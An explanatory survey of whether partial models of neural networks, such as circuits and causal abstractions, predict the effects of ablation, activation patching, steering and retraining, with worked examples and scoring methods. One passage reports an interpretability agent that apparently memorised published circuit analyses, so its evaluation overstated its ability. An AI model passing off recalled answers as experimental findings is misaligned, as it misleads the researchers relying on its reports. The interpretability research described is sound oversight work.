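# Do Partial Models Predict the Effects of Interventions on Large AI Models?

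## What a partial model is and what it is asked to predict

A partial model is a simplified description of a system that leaves out or approximates some of the system's internal components. In AI research, the system is usually a large neural network, such as a language model, that develops its internal workings through training rather than by design. An intervention is a deliberate change to part of such a network. A researcher may switch off a component, push the network's internal state in a chosen direction, change some of its weights (numerical parameters) or train it further. A good partial model would predict how such a change will affect the network's behaviour before a researcher makes the change.

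Most partial models of AI systems come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside trained networks. One of its main activities is searching for circuits, small sets of components that produce a given behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) says the aim of this search is to predict the effects of interventions. The resulting descriptions are rarely complete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an analysis can find one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. How much these omissions reduce the accuracy of a prediction depends on how the network is built and on the intervention.

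### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. At each token's position, it holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream. At first this list encodes only the token and its place in the text. The transformer then updates the list through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. Each head and MLP block computes a result from the residual stream and adds it back.

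Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a "query" computed at one position with a "key" at that position and each earlier one. It converts the matches into weights that sum to one, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of other vectors, the "values". A head "attends to" the positions with large weights. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the block's neurons) and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities.

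Because every component adds its output to the same stream, the final state is a sum:

final residual stream = initial encoding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the sum has 144 terms from heads and 12 from MLP blocks. A component in layer 9 takes as input a stream that already includes the outputs of layers 0 to 8, so removing an early term changes later ones and is not the same as subtracting that term from the sum. The network also rescales the stream before each component uses it. Barez and colleagues treat the scale as fixed for a given input, which is a reasonable approximation until an intervention changes the stream and therefore the scale.

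### Kinds of intervention

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) represents a small network as a chain of equations, H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂). X is the input, Y is the output, and H₁ and H₂ are activations, the values of the internal components for that input. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged.

The simplest case is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant. Mean ablation therefore substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, and resampling ablation substitutes its output on another prompt drawn from such a set.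 *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that both delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts and keep what is constant, such as general grammar. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that resampling averages the effects of many different activations. Mean ablation inserts a single average activation, so the two methods can give different results in a nonlinear network.

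Activation patching runs the network on one prompt while setting a component to the value it takes on another, chosen prompt. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which locates the components that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the first prompt would locate the ones that register the language. Copying activations from an altered prompt into the normal run ("noising") shows which components the behaviour needs, and copying normal activations into the altered run ("denoising") shows which ones are enough to restore it.

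Other interventions aim to produce a different behaviour. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, for instance one that makes refusals more likely. A weight edit changes some of the model's weights, so its effects carry over to every later prompt. Further training also changes weights, often a large number of them. The researcher chooses the training data and the objective, but not the resulting internal change.

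The outcome of an intervention depends on the replacement value, the measure of behaviour and the reference prompts. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave these choices implicit. A prediction about "removing" a head is ambiguous unless all three are specified.

### Matching a system and forecasting its response

Partial models come in several forms. A circuit keeps a few of the network's own components and connections. A replacement model is a copy of the network with some parts swapped for more interpretable approximations. A surrogate is a small model fitted to predict the network's responses, and its internals need not resemble the network's.

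Any of these can succeed by producing the same outputs as the undisturbed network from the same inputs, or by forecasting how the network responds to a change. Asiaee requires a simplified model offered as an explanation of a network to agree with it under corresponding manipulations of their internal variables, as well as on ordinary inputs. Checking this requires a rule that translates the network's states into the simpler model's states, another that translates interventions on the simpler model into interventions on the network, and a declared range of interventions. The range matters because agreement when each internal variable has a 10% chance of being swapped is a much weaker claim than agreement at 50%.

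*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that researchers accept a common kind of replacement model as faithful when its outputs match the original's. A match can rule out only the internal differences that would show up in the outputs.

A small invented system shows how far apart the two achievements can be. Let

Y = A + 0.8 × max(0, 5 − A)

where A is the output of a main component and the second term is a backup. While A is 5 or more, the backup adds nothing. Below 5 it makes up 80% of the shortfall. Suppose that on ordinary inputs A always lies between 5 and 11, with a mean of 8. The partial model Y = A, which leaves the backup out, is then exact, and no quantity of ordinary data will show an error in it.

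If an intervention changes A from 5 to 0, the partial model predicts that Y will fall by 5. Y actually falls by only 1, to 4, because the backup supplies the other 4. If A had started at 8, the predicted fall would have been 8 and the actual fall 4. The partial model predicts the effects of other interventions exactly. For example, moving A from 8 to 6 lowers Y by 2, as predicted. The model is also right about any mean or resampling ablation, because the substituted value stays within A's usual range. Only an intervention that takes A below 5 reveals that the model omits the backup.

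The result can also mislead someone who has no partial model. A researcher who ablates A when its value is 5 and sees Y drop by 1 might conclude that A supplies a fifth of the output, when it supplies all of it in the undisturbed system. Ablating the backup alone changes nothing, and ablating both together lowers Y by 5, so the separate effects do not add up to the joint one. Heimersheim and Nanda compare backups to an OR-gate, in which either input is enough. Noising one input has no effect, while denoising either one restores the behaviour. Real language models contain similar arrangements, and researchers call the partial recovery they produce self-repair.

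### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The best-known natural case comes from a task that Wang and colleagues named indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next token is "Mary". A simple procedure can solve the task by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. It ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49% because other words could also follow. Researchers still use the task, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured an accuracy of 79.7% on its own prompts.

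Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the logits by patching one path at a time, and found a circuit of 26 heads. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role on the sample prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
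| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition, using what the Previous Token heads wrote |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Reduce the Name Movers' attention to "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Replace much of the Name Movers' contribution after their ablation |

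This model is partial because it leaves out 118 of the 144 heads and takes the MLP blocks as given, although the network cannot do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first are missing.

Part of the account reduces to an even smaller model. The S-Inhibition heads carry two signals: which name occurs twice and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues patched in six versions of these heads' outputs, combining an intact or reversed position signal with an intact, random or reversed name signal. They fitted the formula 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name to the six resulting logit differences, counting each signal as +1 when intact, 0 when random and −1 when reversed. Its mean error is 7% of the undisturbed logit difference. The formula summarizes the six results well with only two coefficients, and it suggests that the two signals' effects nearly add. Testing whether it also predicts would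 require an intervention whose result was not used to fit it.

The Name Movers behaved differently. They have the strongest direct effect in favour of the right answer, so adding up direct effects predicts that removing them would greatly reduce the logit difference. But when Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, it fell by only 5%. Other heads that had contributed little until then compensated for most of the loss, and the researchers added eight of them to the circuit as Backup Name Movers. They would have had little reason to include these heads if they had studied only the undisturbed network.

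### Why forecast what one can simply try

Anyone with access to a network's weights can run an intervention, measure its effect exactly, undo the change and run it again. So there is little point in predicting the effect of intervening on a single attention head in GPT-2 small.

The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Erramilli (2026) notes in *Mechanistic Tomography* that for n single effects there are n(n − 1)/2 pair effects, which comes to 10,296 pairs for the heads of GPT-2 small and about 500 billion for a set of a million finer-grained features. Even a single intervention usually takes a full run of the network, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that one run per component may be impractical for large models, long prompts or very small components.

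A model fitted to the results of some interventions can partly predict the results of others. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) fitted a predictive model to the results of interventions on a small synthetic network, then tested it on interventions that had not yet been run. As the number of observed pair interventions rose from 4 to 56, the mean error on the unseen ones fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. However, using these forecasts to choose actions did not significantly beat using a simple record of past results. The advantage was concentrated in decisions about redundant components, where the effect of one component depends on another.

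Some changes are also slow or risky to try. Further training takes computing time, and a weight edit or a steering direction may do damage on prompts no one thought to check. Erramilli built an example of such a side effect in a small transformer trained on sequences from two independent hidden processes. Steering along a direction that mixed the two cut the error in the target quantity from 25.02 to 4.81, but it also roughly doubled movement in the unrelated quantity, from 0.037 to 0.079. Someone who forecast only the target would have counted this as a success. Erramilli also requires that an estimate used to guide an intervention predict the effect at the size that will be applied, since the partial model in the backup example is perfect for small changes and badly wrong for large ones.

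The remaining reason is scientific. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. On this view, someone who knows what a component does should be able to predict the downstream effects of ablating it, and a wrong prediction is evidence against their explanation of the component.

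A correct prediction counts more in a partial model's favour when it is more surprising. The IOI circuit relies on detecting which name occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues reasoned that repeating both names in the prompt should cause errors. When they added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, the network ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. The prediction was correct and the control was well chosen. But the researchers changed the prompt, not the network's internals, and they conceded that someone could have found such prompts without knowing about the circuit, given enough effort.

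## When leaving parts out is harmless in theory

Some partial models predict the effects of interventions perfectly despite what they omit. In the backup example, the omission caused no errors until an intervention pushed A below 5. The theory of causal abstraction gives a general condition under which a simpler model will predict the effects of a given set of interventions without error, however much detail it leaves out.

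### The condition for a harmless simplification

The theory describes both the detailed system and the simpler model as structural causal models, which are sets of equations like the chain Asiaee uses for a small network. Each variable's equation is called its mechanism. Running the model means applying the mechanisms in order until every variable has a value. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a hard intervention as one that replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. Ablation and activation patching work this way. Steering keeps the mechanism and adds something to its result. The theory also covers this kind of change.

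Comparing a detailed model L with a simpler model H takes two translation rules, of the sort Asiaee requires. The rule τ converts a complete state of L into a state of H, and the rule ω converts interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i)

On the left side, we intervene on the detailed model and then simplify the outcome, while on the right side we simplify first and then intervene. If the two sides always match, H alone is enough to work out, at H's level of detail, the effect of any intervention that ω covers. The condition does not constrain H for interventions that ω does not cover.

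### Dropping one variable of three

Consider a system with an input A and two further variables:

B = 2A
Y = A + B

On ordinary runs, Y equals both 3A and 1.5B. Two partial models, each missing one variable, therefore fit undisturbed data exactly, but they perform very differently under intervention. Suppose A starts at 4, which makes B equal 8 and Y equal 12.

| Dropped variable | Partial model | Intervention | Y in the full system | Y in the partial model |
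|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Y = 3A | Set A to 10 | 30 | 30 |
| A | Y = 1.5B | Set B to 0 | 4 | 0 |

Dropping B is harmless because B only passes on the influence of A, which the direct rule Y = 3A already includes. The same is not true of A, because it affects both B and Y. On ordinary runs B reliably indicates the value of A, but it no longer does when B is set by hand. If B is set to 0, Y equals A, which could be anything, so no function of B alone can give the right answer. Statisticians call an omitted common cause like A a confounder. Confounders are a constant problem for models of brains, because most of the neurons that drive the recorded ones are not recorded.

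Leaving out B is harmless only for some interventions. If we hold B at 0 and set A to 10, Y is 10, but the partial model Y = 3A still gives 30. The partial model has no variable B, so this intervention has no counterpart in it under ω. The forecast of 30 comes from using the model outside the range of interventions for which it is an abstraction.

Leaving a variable out of a description is also different from switching it off in the network. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Three neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁) and x₁ + x₂, and the output is half their total. For the inputs 7 and 3, the neurons hold 4, 0 and 10, and the output is 7. They drop the third neuron from the model by rewriting the output rule to take x₁ + x₂ directly from the inputs. The smaller model still gives 7, whereas setting that neuron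 to zero in the network would give 2. A bad result after an ablation may therefore show only that the neuron's contribution was not rerouted, rather than that a description without the neuron must predict badly.

Besides dropping variables, an abstraction can merge variables or merge values of a variable. Merging values is harmless if they all have the same effects. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. A model that records only whether the target is red predicts the pecking as well as one that distinguishes crimson from scarlet.

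### Interchange interventions as the test

To check the condition on a real network, researchers need interventions they can carry out in both models. They usually use interchange interventions, which extend activation patching. The researcher patches values from a "source" input into the network's run on a "base" input, makes the matching swap in the simpler model, and compares the two outputs.

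A common test case is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm computes P (whether the first two objects match) and Q (whether the last two match), then checks whether P equals Q. For the base input circle, circle, circle, square, P is true and Q is false, so the answer is "false". For a source input that starts with square, circle, P is false. Putting this value of P into the base run changes the algorithm's answer to "true". If some group of neurons carries P, then copying their activations from the source run into the base run should also change the network's answer to "true".

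Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to implement the equality algorithm for three shapes. The network agreed with the algorithm on all 81 possible inputs and on all of the more than half a million possible interventions with up to two sources.

In trained networks, though, P may not correspond to any particular set of neurons. A method called distributed alignment search therefore looks for a rotation of a layer's activations that puts P and Q in separate coordinates. It uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until swaps in the rotated coordinates have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The resulting accuracy is partly a product of this fitting, so researchers need to measure it on swaps that they did not use in the search.

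Interchange interventions are also limited to inserting values that the network reaches on some input. The partial model Y = A in the backup example would therefore score 100%, even though it wrongly predicts the effect of zero ablation. A perfect score is much stronger evidence for predictions about further swaps of the same kind than for predictions about zero ablation or strong steering, which can push activations to values that no input produces.

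Exact agreement is rare outside hand-built examples, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. This requires a measure of distance between the two sides of the condition, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic, such as the mean, to summarize the distances. Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case that measures only whether the final outputs agree.

Their example compares ordinary addition with a model that adds only multiples of ten. Rounding each number down to a multiple of ten turns 17 + 25 into 10 + 20 = 30, whereas the true sum of 42 rounds down to 40. The simpler model is wrong by ten whenever the final digits add up to ten or more, and is otherwise exactly right. Its mean error is 4.5, its worst-case error is ten, and its error on round numbers alone is zero. An approximate score therefore means little without the distribution of interventions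 used to calculate it.

### Which actions count as which interventions

So far the condition assumes that everyone agrees which real action carries out which intervention. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) distinguish actions, which people perform on a real system, from interventions, which are operations in a model. They call the rule that matches the two an interpretation. Under their definition, a model's validity depends on both the set of interventions and the interpretation. The model must give the right result for every action that the interpretation matches to an intervention in the set.

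They illustrate this with a stylized model of cholesterol. Two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, vary independently, and the average severity of heart disease is

2 × LDL − HDL

A partial model merges LDL and HDL into total cholesterol. In undisturbed data, each extra unit of the total goes with an extra half unit of heart disease, so the partial model predicts that raising total cholesterol by one unit will raise heart disease by ½. This is right for an action that raises LDL and HDL by half a unit each. Raising only LDL or only HDL by one unit also raises the total by one, but the LDL increase raises heart disease by 2 and the HDL increase lowers it by 1. The same partial model is therefore valid for a narrow range of actions and invalid for a wider one.

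A defender of the partial model could object that raising LDL alone is not a proper intervention on total cholesterol, but the same defence could excuse any failed prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine a conversation in which Sofia believes that A causes B and asks Omar to test this by setting B to 5. When A changes too, she concludes that he must have intervened on A as well, and she accepts his attempt only once the results match her prediction. They prove that under Sofia's rule, every model that fits the data collected without interventions counts as valid, so no experiment could refute it.

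The rule is hard to avoid, because it follows from four requirements that look reasonable separately:

- An action that produces the same results as an intervention in the model counts as that intervention.
- The same action cannot count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model covers.
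- An action that creates new dependencies between variables does not count as an intervention.

Anyone who wants a testable model has to give up at least one of these. For instance, a researcher could accept only interventions that cut a variable off completely from its usual causes, or only the simplest action that achieves the desired change. Either restriction allows an experiment to contradict the model, but the researcher has to choose it before seeing the result.

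Jørgensen and colleagues regard neural networks as an exception at the level of individual neurons, because the network's own code determines what it means to set a neuron to a value. The ambiguity returns with higher-level variables. In their example, a developer who wants to make a language model more honest might use human feedback on its answers, or constitutional AI, which trains a model using a set of written principles. There is no shared convention for deciding whether these are the same intervention. A forecast about "increasing honesty" therefore can't be tested until someone specifies which training procedures it covers and what else they may change.

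### The objection that any algorithm fits any network

The rule τ, which translates the network's states, causes a different problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) generalizes distributed alignment search by replacing the rotation with an arbitrary invertible function, called an alignment map. The map describes a layer's activations in new coordinates. A researcher swaps some of those coordinates between two runs, then converts the result back into ordinary activations.

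They prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task passes interchange intervention tests as an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as they are for text, and that the algorithm's steps can be matched in order to the network's layers. It also assumes that every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable and, for each possible output, has some state that leads to it.

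The assumptions suggest why the result holds almost regardless of how the network solves the task. If a layer's state still identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover everything the algorithm would compute from that input. If every output has some state that leads to it, the map can convert a swap into a state that produces the answer the algorithm requires.

Such a map might exist but be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They used the indirect object identification task and models from the open Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With non-linear maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with trained models of 31 million and 70 million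 parameters that cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task only around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every step they checked.

These accuracies come from held-out examples, so the maps had not simply memorized their training data. The most likely explanation is that the maps did much of the computation themselves. Such a high score is little help in predicting how the network will respond to any other change.

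The choice of map also affected more specific conclusions. On the hierarchical equality task, linear maps lost accuracy in the third layer of a small network, so the algorithm's variables seemed easier to find in earlier layers. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps. The one exception to the general pattern was an algorithm that copies the first object. It stayed near 50% accuracy with every type of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps being too small.

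### Replies that restrict the mapping

The most common reply is to allow only simple maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make the permitted class of maps part of the claim, so that a network implements an algorithm relative to, say, linear maps. They use a small logic circuit to show what a looser class would allow. After a complicated translation, changing one variable of the algorithm means replacing two of the circuit's mechanisms at once, one with a constant and the other with a new function. The circuit then arguably doesn't contain that variable in any useful sense.

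There is also some evidence that linear maps are a reasonable choice for neural networks. Later parts of a network can easily read linearly encoded information. Researchers have found linear encodings of variables involved in arithmetic, sentiment and factual recall, among other tasks. In a network trained on hierarchical equality, a rotation was enough to reveal the algorithm, although no grouping of the original neurons worked. In 2025 Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable in non-linear form. But a linear map would miss part of the structure in some small recurrent networks they cite, which were trained to repeat sequences and store a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction.

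The Pythia results give the restriction some support. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. Unlike the eight-layer map, they could therefore distinguish a network that had learned something from one that had not. Sutter and colleagues accept that the restriction avoids the trivial result, but they object that nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow if some information is encoded non-linearly. Earlier researchers had the same dispute about probes, small classifiers that read information out of a network's activations. Some corrected for how much a probe could memorize, and others reported its accuracy together with its complexity. Both practices would help here, and so would running every map on an untrained network as a control.

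Linear comparisons can also separate networks that use different algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of two networks by altering components outside their circuits. They test whether linear similarity between activations can distinguish one network's variants from the other's. A score of 1 means it can't distinguish them, which suggests a shared algorithm. On indirect object identification, the scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

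Restricting the map does not guarantee a unique answer, however. Sun and Toneva cite a result by Méloux and colleagues that the relationship between algorithms and circuits is many-to-many. Two algorithms can pass the same interchange tests and still give different predictions for an untried intervention. A forecaster who has tested an algorithm on one family of interventions therefore also has to test it on the family they want to predict. The same holds for replacement models, where the approximated parts add another source of error.

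### Partial models that depend on a policy

A partial model can also go wrong because of how the actions in its training data were chosen. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in agents that learn to earn rewards. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. Many agents, including DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, plan with a partial model that forecasts rewards from a sequence of actions without forecasting every observation along the way.

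Their simplest example is a decision problem called FuzzyBear. An agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, each with a probability of 50%. Hugging the teddy bear earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5 and running away earns 0. The partial model forecasts the reward for "visit the forest, then hug" and leaves out which bear the agent meets. The correct forecast for an agent that hugs regardless of the bear is

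0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25

Suppose, though, that the training data come from an agent that tries to hug teddy bears and run from grizzlies but does the opposite by mistake 5% of the time. Then 95% of the hugs in the data involve a teddy bear, and the model learns that a hug earns an average of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.925. That figure describes the data accurately but is misleading when used for planning. If the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, planning with the model leads it to choose the forest, where even the best policy earns an average of only 0.5. Rezende and colleagues mention a medical version of the mistake, in which a model learns that leaving hospital makes people healthy.

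Like the dropped variable A in the three-variable system, the bear influences both the action and the reward, so leaving the bear out of the model makes the action a proxy for it. More data from the same policy would only make the model more confident in its wrong estimate.

An agent could avoid the problem by choosing its training actions at random, without looking at the bear, but in a complex environment it would then need an enormous amount of data to reach interesting situations. It could also reweight the old data to imitate a new policy, but this requires refitting the model for every policy and becomes unreliable when the new policy differs greatly from the old one.

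Rezende and colleagues instead give the partial model one more variable, z, taken from the agent's own computation at a point between its internal state and its action. Once z is known, the state provides no further information about which action the agent will take. The model learns the reward for each combination of z and action, and then averages over z:

expected reward if the agent is made to take an action = average over z of the expected reward given z and that action

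The average weights each value of z by its overall frequency, regardless of which action followed. In FuzzyBear, let z be the action the agent intends. Half the time it intends to hug, and a hug earns 1. The other half it intends to run, and a mistaken hug earns −0.5. The average for hugging is therefore 0.25, which is correct. The model can also evaluate a policy that always follows the intention, which earns 0.5, so the agent correctly stays at home. The model doesn't need to include what the bear looks like. It needs examples of every action with every value of z, however, and data from an agent that never made mistakes would contain no examples of hugging a grizzly.

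Rezende and colleagues call a model causally correct with respect to a set of interventions, here changes to the policy, if it stays accurate after any of them. The remedy works because researchers control how the agent computes its actions and can record z directly, which is rarely possible when the data come from people.

The economist Robert Lucas made the same argument about economic policy in 1976. Economists were forecasting the effects of new policies from relationships in past data, such as the one between inflation and unemployment. Lucas pointed out that these relationships depended on how people had decided to act under the old policies. A new policy would change their expectations and therefore their decisions, so a model could fit the past well and still mispredict the new policy's effects. A partial model of a neural network can fail in a similar way, because further training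 can change the omitted mechanisms that produced the regularities in the original data.

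## How forecasts of interventions are tested and scored

The best evidence for a partial model is its performance on held-out interventions, whose results were not used to build it. But these tests can still mislead if, for example, the metric is badly chosen and gives a perfect score to a forecast in which every number is ten times too large.

### The steps of a sound test

A sound test begins by specifying which interventions the forecasts cover: the components, the replacement values or steering strengths, the prompts and the measure of behaviour. The forecaster then commits to the forecasts before seeing any results. Someone runs the interventions, compares the forecasts' errors with those of simple rules, and reports the errors separately for each type and strength of intervention. An overall average could hide a serious failure, such as the one in the backup example when A falls below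 5.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, followed most of these steps with image classifiers. They wanted to predict a classifier's output on a given image after setting a random set of its components to zero. Their partial model gives each component a fixed score:

predicted output = constant + sum of the scores of the components left on

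The largest classifier, a vision transformer, had 82,944 components, each a row of a weight matrix. For each image they ran 200,000 ablations, each of a random 5% of the components, fitted the scores by linear regression, and predicted the results of new random ablations. They also varied the proportion of components ablated, to test the rule on interventions weaker or stronger than those it was fitted to. The rule beat four baselines at every proportion tested, in all three classifiers.

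New random subsets still resemble the old ones, since each removes scattered, unrelated components. Predicting their effects accurately is weaker evidence that a method can predict the effect of removing a group of components that work together. Shah and colleagues partly tested this by using the scores to choose ablations meant to correct particular errors or make a classifier "forget" a class.

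Forecasts should also cover what will stay the same. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that several accounts of a component's role can fit the same intervention effect. They recommend stating the role first, then working out which quantities should change and which should not. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) does this for internal features that seem to detect ungrammatical sentences. It makes three predictions, each of which can fail separately: ablating the features should affect ungrammatical sentences, leave grammatical ones stable, and affect the first group more than the second.

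Holding out interventions is harder when the forecaster is a language model, because it may have read the results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that runs experiments to explain the components of a circuit. On six published circuit analyses, its explanations seemed competitive with those of human experts. But the model had apparently memorised at least one of the analyses and could guess others from superficial cues. A simpler version that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments did about as well.

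The published answers were not always reliable either. One attention head in Pythia-160M was reported to attend to the previous token, but on 150 samples of ordinary text it attended most to that token only 42% of the time. Running new interventions avoids both problems.

### Simple rules a forecast should beat

The simplest baseline forecasts no effect, and it is hard to beat when most interventions in the test do very little. A second forecasts an effect proportional to the size of the change in the activations. A partial model that does no better than this captures only that larger changes have larger effects. A third uses a linear rule, such as adding up the measured effects of single interventions or multiplying each change by the output's gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a very small change.

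In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their forecasts with those of several linear and near-linear rules. They studied mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many small networks ("experts") and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Replacing one expert changes the input to later layers, which may then select different experts, and this can make the output jump. Gradients describe smooth changes and miss these jumps. Their method adds an estimate of the effect of later changes in expert selection to a gradient-based forecast. They calculate this estimate from router scores and expert outputs in the run without the intervention, and don't fit anything to the results of interventions.

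Each method forecast the change in the logit difference between two answers to a multiple-choice question. On one set of questions given to the model Qwen3.6, the mean absolute error was 0.068 logits for a simple gradient rule, 0.063 for a more elaborate one that also used second derivatives, and 0.025 for the new method. Xu and colleagues also measured how many of the five most influential combinations out of 32 each method identified. On Qwen3.6, the new method found 79%, compared with 63% for the elaborate gradient rule and 69% for adding up measured single effects. On Gemma4, its lead over the gradient rule was only 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.5, so it could be due to chance.

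They then checked that the omitted switches caused the error. When they forced later layers of Qwen3.6 to keep their original experts, the gradient rule's error fell from 0.0553 to 0.0002, while the interventions kept 91% of their average effect. This is unusually direct evidence of which missing part makes a forecast inaccurate. But the method isn't yet a practical shortcut, because making the forecasts takes more computation than running the interventions.

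A control intervention can also serve as a baseline. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) steered three language models towards behaviours such as concision and refusal, and measured the side effects on 67 behaviours using a four-point scale. The median statistically significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects were not just a result of disturbing the network.

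Ong and colleagues also tested a common rule of thumb, that two steering directions pointing the same way will affect each other's behaviours. The best version of this rule explained at most 23% of the variation in held-out side effects. Any such rule must forecast the same effect for A on B as for B on A, but the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of the pairs where both were significant. For example, steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

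### Scores that disagree

Suppose four interventions have true effects of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a partial model forecasts 1, 2, 3 and 4. Every sign is right, and so is the order, so the rank correlation is 1. Cosine similarity treats the forecasts and the true effects as two arrows and measures how closely their directions agree:

cosine = sum of (forecast × true effect) / √(sum of forecasts² × sum of true effects²)

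Here this is 3 / √(30 × 0.3) = 1, also a perfect score. Normalised squared error takes size into account:

normalised squared error = sum of (forecast − true effect)² / sum of (true effect)²

The forecasts are too high by 0.9, 1.8, 2.7 and 3.6. The squares of these errors sum to 24.3, and dividing by 0.3 gives a score of 81. By this measure, the partial model does far worse than a forecast of no effect, which would score 1. A perfect forecast would score 0.

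| Forecasts | Signs right | Rank correlation | Cosine | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 81 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 | 4 of 4 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 every time | 4 of 4 | undefined | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 0 every time | 0 of 4 | undefined | undefined | 1 |

The third row shows that a forecast can score well without distinguishing between the interventions. It predicts 0.25 every time, and it has a high cosine and a low squared error because it matches the average effect. Dividing the squared error by the squared deviations of the true effects from their mean, instead of by their squares, would raise it to 1. That version of the score is better for testing whether a partial model can tell interventions apart.

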